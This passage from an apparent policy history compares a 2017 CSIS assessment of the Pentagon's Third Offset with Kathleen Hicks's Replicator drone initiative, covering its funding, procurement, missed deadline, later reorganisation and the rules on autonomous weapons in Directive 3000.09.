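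Ellman expected the change of administration to slow everything down, with important jobs empty for months. Support from Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, might help some form of the strategy survive. A quarrel with allies would disrupt joint projects and make it harder to buy technology from foreign companies.

Other obstacles were unrelated to the election. The Pentagon's personnel system made it hard to bring innovators into senior posts, and the department could not match commercial salaries. Many technology companies saw no business case for defence work. They worried about intellectual property, because a firm that sells the same software to everyone has a lot to lose if a government contract gives away rights to it. Cost accounting also put them off, because a defence contract may require a firm to record and justify, under special rules,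 costs it would normally keep to itself.

Ellman predicted that any successor to the Third Offset would face these difficulties, and they persisted over the next year. In December 2017 the Congressional Research Service reported that the procurement system still failed to attract commercial interest and that the Pentagon still struggled to compete for scientists and engineers. Congress had tried to help by splitting the job of the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer from February 2018, so that one under secretary could concentrate on research and engineering while another handled acquisition. The split might give new technology a stronger advocate, but it does not raise salaries or ease companies' concerns about their intellectual property.

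### What the articles leave out

Neither article says which existing programmes the Pentagon should cut to pay for new ones, or how many of any new weapon it would need. More surprisingly, neither discusses artificial intelligence or autonomy, the technologies that Work had put at the centre of the strategy. The four lessons would apply equally well to other new weapons, such as a tank. The Defense One article carries a photograph of the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed Navy aircraft, but the text never mentions it.

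As a result, the articles contain nothing about the safety, reliability or control of autonomous weapons. They do not consider how officers should test software that keeps learning after the test, or what a drone should do when jamming cuts it off from its operator. The subject had come up at the conference, where Carter promised that a human being would always take part in decisions to use force, though none of the session titles on the agenda from Hunter and colleagues refers to it. Both articles are short pieces about managing innovation, which may explain the omission, and the full report may not share it.

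The recommendation closest to advice on safety is the one for more experiments and full-scale exercises. An exercise with realistic jamming could expose an unreliable drone before troops used it in combat. But CSIS wanted exercises so that American forces would adapt faster than their rivals. Speed was also a theme of its closing advice, which compared technological competition to a series of jump balls in basketball, with possession going to the nations that react fastest. Carter had made a similar point in his keynote, quoted by The Cipher Brief, saying that leadership often depends on who can "out-innovate faster than everyone else". Careful testing takes time, and an official who followed this advice without matching advice on safety could easily come to see testing as a delay.

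Others in Washington were already working on the question. Work faced it at a Brookings event on military innovation on 5 December 2016, when the discussion turned to ethical concerns about the new systems. In September 2017, CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the Navy, published an 84-page study of AI and autonomy in the Third Offset (CNA, 2017). CNA concluded that the United States could make these technologies militarily effective while keeping to its longstanding principles, and set out four efforts that the Pentagon should begin in the near term.

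## Replicator and AI adoption under Hicks, set against the 2017 conclusions

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, in a speech to a defence industry association. She said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The United States would respond with attritable systems, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her describing these as "small, smart, cheap, and many", unlike the "large, exquisite, expensive, and few" platforms that the Pentagon usually bought and, in her view, still needed. She aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest.

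According to Washington Technology's *DOD looks to counter China by accelerating drone acquisition, production* (2023), she also argued that drones put fewer people in danger and that the military can produce them closer to the fighting. She expected them to keep working with poor communications or none, the conditions that Work had told the 2016 conference to train for. In a second speech nine days later, as the Department of Defense reported, she said such systems could help "a determined defender stop a larger aggressor", a description that fits Taiwan.

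### How Hicks organised and paid for it

Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, give the fullest account of how Replicator came about. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter, so this is an insiders' defence of their own work, though they admit to several mistakes. Hicks's staff had identified more than 40 barriers to innovation in the department. The worst barrier lay between a working prototype and mass production, where many promising systems ran out of money or support. In June 2023 her adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested making one big bet on a single kind of equipment, which would force officials to remove the barriers. An early nickname for the plan was "Trojan Horse".

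Hicks chose drones because the services had been slow to adopt them for decades. She had watched Robert Gates struggle to interest the Air Force in the Predator, and later seen the Navy reduce a carrier-based strike drone to a refuelling tanker. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, was also asking for attritable systems.

The services bought the equipment for Replicator, while the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, coordinated the work and looked for obstacles. Replicator did not create a new office or programme. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chaired a steering group that met every quarter. Officials saved time by doing several steps at once. For example, a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service normally confirm in turn that the military needs a system, passing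 a memo from one office to the next. For Replicator, they joined a secure call together instead. Choosing systems can take one to two years, but Hicks approved the first group in December 2023, less than four months after her speech.

Funding caused more trouble. Hicks said at first that the initiative would need no new money, according to Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won't Need New Funding*. In March 2024 she put the cost at about $1 billion over two years (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). The two statements are compatible, because her team had expected to find the first $500 million in existing budgets. She and Sherman now think that giving the figure earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. She had also told reporters that the cost was about 0.5 percent of the defence budget, but $500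 million a year is closer to 0.06 percent. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

### What the Pentagon bought

When the Pentagon announced the first group in May 2024, it named only one system, the Switchblade 600, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The Switchblade is a loitering munition, which flies over an area until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Troops can launch it from land, ships or aircraft, according to 256 Today's *Defense community increasing pace of innovation, Hicks says*. The first deliveries came within weeks of the announcement.

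Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Final Speech, Hicks Touts Work to Thwart China's A2/AD Strategy* adds undersea vehicles, quadcopters and the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle to the list. In November 2024 the Pentagon announced a second group of purchases, which also included software to let different kinds of drones work together while an enemy attacks their communications. By then more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. That was progress on a problem Ellman had described in 2016, that many technology firms saw no business case for defence work.

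In September 2024 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin decided that Replicator 2 would focus on defending important bases and troop concentrations against small drones. The Pentagon planned to request money for it in the 2026 budget, according to *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024).

### Did it meet the deadline?

Replicator probably did not field thousands of systems within its 24-month deadline. The best public evidence comes from a Brookings event on 21 August 2025, a week before the deadline. A former military official from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) said there that "hundreds" of systems had reached the forces by the time he left in June, with thousands more on contract. He was evidently T.S. Allen, whom the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) lists as the former director of Replicator's first phase. To reach even two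 thousand by the deadline, manufacturers would have had to deliver more in under three months than in the previous thirteen.

Hicks said in January 2025 that Replicator was on track. She and Sherman now write that they cannot say whether it met the goal in time, though it may have since. They mention that high winds and wildfires in California had interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

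### Replicator under the next administration

Replicator survived the change of administration, but under other names. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the first phase had moved, partly because of delays, to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. Replicator 2 went to a counter-drone task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. Congress had meanwhile passed a law providing $500 million that closely matched the initiative's second-year request. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of systems Replicator had bought, but they do not expect the Pentagon to confirm a figure.

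The organisation kept changing in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported in June that officials would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if Congress did not approve an extra $350 billion. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation from Congress. He wants to establish it by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that DIU's director is one of the two leaders of the interim project. Vincent mentions neither Replicator nor the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, so any claim that the command grew out of them is a guess.

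### AI adoption and the rules for autonomous weapons

Hicks began her work on AI with data, because the department's records were stored in separate systems that often could not exchange them. In May 2021 she issued five "data decrees" to make data easier to find, share and trust. In a second memorandum that month, on responsible AI, she reaffirmed the ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

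Hicks then sent data scientists to every combatant command. The department also set up a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and recruited Craig Martell, head of machine learning at Lyft, to run it. In a May 2023 speech, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Keynote Address*, Hicks said his task was to speed up adoption "from boardroom to battlefield". The Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy of November 2023 replaced separate strategies for AI and data. It favoured getting software to users early and improving it from their feedback.

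Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Carter issued the first version in 2012, as deputy secretary, and Hicks signed a revision in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each target, so it leaves open the same question as Carter's promise at the 2016 conference. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case, so Hicks, who had set Replicator's deadline, could also waive a review that might delay it. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, drew attention to this kind of pressure within three months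 of the launch.

### A clear problem

A footnote by Hicks and Sherman credits the 2017 Defense One article to Hicks and Hunter. The article's four lessons are therefore Hicks's own advice, and it is fair to judge her record by them.

Hicks followed the first lesson, to state the military problem clearly, better than the Pentagon had in 2014. The steering group's charter limited the group to one operational gap at a time. The gap had to affect several services and need closing within the five years of a budget plan. It also had to be one that the Pentagon was closing too slowly and that commercial technology might help close.

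Replicator was less clear to outsiders. "Mass" describes the size of China's forces but doesn't explain how thousands of drones should counter them. Subcommittee chairman Mike Gallagher was still asking what Replicator was and whether it could work at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2023. In written testimony for the committee's *Outside Perspectives on DoD's Replicator Program* (2023), the analyst Bryan Clark complained that officials had said little about the program and saw "little evidence" that industry could produce thousands of useful systems in time.

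Hicks kept the details secret to stop China from stealing designs or preparing a defence. But the 2017 article had argued that companies offer better solutions when the military explains its problem, and Hicks and Sherman concede that the secrecy was jarring for commercial firms. Paparo revealed more in June 2024, when he told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones to delay an invasion. So Replicator had at least an outline of an operational concept, and his command's needs had helped determine what it would buy.

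### Room for other problems

The second lesson in the Defense One article was not to neglect problems outside the leadership's current priority, but the article did not explain how to rank them. Hicks chose to take them in turn, with about 18 months for each. Replicator 2 dealt with a threat that American troops faced in the Middle East and at bases in the United States, as well as in Asia. The first phase included the Switchblade and small drones for infantry companies, so it also helped ground forces, which the 2017 article said earlier frameworks had neglected. Hicks assured Gallagher that she would not cut long-range missiles to pay for any of this.

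Tackling one problem at a time is slow, however. Austin chose the counter-drone mission thirteen months after Hicks's speech, when the Houthis in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones for most of a year. The bias towards China that Hicks and Hunter had criticised in 2017 was now official policy. That bias is easier to defend in a single initiative than in a department-wide strategy, and Hicks's May 2023 speech did discuss Russia, Iran and North Korea.

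### Concepts and exercises

Hicks did more to act on the third lesson before Replicator than through it. In 2021 Austin approved a Joint Warfighting Concept, a shared account of how the services would fight a major opponent. Hicks created a competition in which the services proposed joint experiments based on the concept, and Congress provided more than $270 million for the first round. Of the first 23 projects the department field-tested, nine were mature enough for the services to develop further. In 2017 she had complained that people who ran experiments struggled to get money, and the competition was a serious attempt to help them.

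Replicator drew on some of those experiments, but Hicks announced how many systems she wanted before she had chosen any. A year later she said units were learning to use them in ways "that we didn't even consider at first", according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024). That is a good result for an experiment, but it also suggests that the Pentagon bought the systems before it had fully planned how to use them.

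The services still had much of this work to do in 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* that the Navy created a centre in September to work out how it will use unmanned systems in battle. The Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the "slow and incomplete" use of battlefield lessons in training and doctrine in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

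### Alliances and surprise

Hicks and Hunter had put alliances first among American advantages, but allies hardly appear in the public record of Replicator. Hicks still praised AUKUS, the technology partnership with Britain and Australia, in her May 2023 speech. Clark (2024) reported in *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* that she told a London audience in December 2024 that partners were a lasting strength. She hoped Replicator would help allied drone makers as well as American ones. But American commands set the requirements, American services bought the systems, and secrecy probably made it harder to include allies.

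Mass-producing drones was not an American strength either. The Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. Hicks put her faith in American ingenuity, and VOA quoted her as saying that China could never "blunt, steal, or copy" it.

Replicator came closest to the 2017 article in its handling of surprise. The article had left open what to reveal and what to hide. Hicks publicised the aim and the deadline and kept most of the systems secret. Chinese state television responded within days with a programme that featured a hologram of her, which shows that Beijing had noticed but not that it was deterred. Hicks quoted Chinese reactions that called the plan "a fantasy", and a missed deadline would make that view more convincing.

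### Resemblance and influence

These similarities do not show that the 2017 work shaped Replicator. Hicks and Sherman cite the Defense One article once in 130 footnotes, to support a remark that labels change during reforms. They use the words "Third Offset" only in that footnote.

Her May 2023 speech is better evidence. She listed "Offset strategies" among the labels the Pentagon had given innovation over the years, alongside Transformation and the revolution in military affairs. Whatever the label, she said, the aim was to "exploit change as an opportunity to add military value". This closely matches the 2017 report's argument that the Third Offset was the latest in a long line of frameworks. The idea had evidently stayed with her, but it concerns how to manage innovation and gives no reason to buy drones.

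Her later lists of lessons also differ from the one she wrote with Hunter. Olay reports four lessons from January 2025 in *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*: focus on top priorities, deliver results, use American advantages, and watch one's own words and actions. The 2026 history has five, about goals, incentives, leadership, implementation and communication. The main addition is execution, which the 2017 article barely discussed. Neither later list has a separate lesson on concepts and exercises.

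Other explanations have more support. Hicks and Sherman name China's military build-up as the main motive. They took Gates as their model for pushing a purchase through the bureaucracy, because he had rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The war in Ukraine exposed the weakness of the defence industry, and Hicks called the war "a window into how future wars will be waged". But it is easy to exaggerate the war's influence on the original plan, because mass production of drones in Ukraine was only beginning to grow in the summer of 2023.

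She also inherited institutions from the years of the Third Offset. Carter had founded DIU, which coordinated Replicator, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which wrote Replicator's secrecy rules. Sherman had written Carter's 2016 speeches about a swarm of tiny drones. The Third Offset therefore probably influenced Replicator more than the CSIS assessment of it did. The case that the assessment influenced AI policy is weaker still, since the 2017 article did not discuss AI and Carter's directive on autonomous weapons was four years old by the time of the conference.

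### Cheap mass and the technical lead

In *Replicator*, Holmes saw the initiative as an attempt to offset China's numbers "on the cheap and in a hurry", and wanted proof that it would work. It was an unusual offset because Hicks promised to counter mass with mass, while an offset strategy is supposed to avoid matching a rival's strength. But she proposed a different kind of mass, answering ships and missiles with small drones rather than more ships.

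Work had wanted a technical advantage that would transform whole campaigns, though he conceded that it might last only five years. Replicator needed only drones that were good enough, cheap and available by 2025, even if China could build ones that were as good or better. This avoids part of Hasik's objection that the United States might not keep a lead in AI, but it makes the outcome depend on manufacturing, and China has more factories.

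Hunter's work in the same years was closer to the original strategy. As the Air Force's head of acquisition, he oversaw the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone that will carry weapons or sensors alongside crewed fighters. This is what Work had called human-machine combat teaming. Hunter reported to Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden and another speaker at the 2016 conference. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first test aircraft. Kendall wanted each one to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35. That is cheap for a combat aircraft, but the Air Force could not afford to lose thousands of them.
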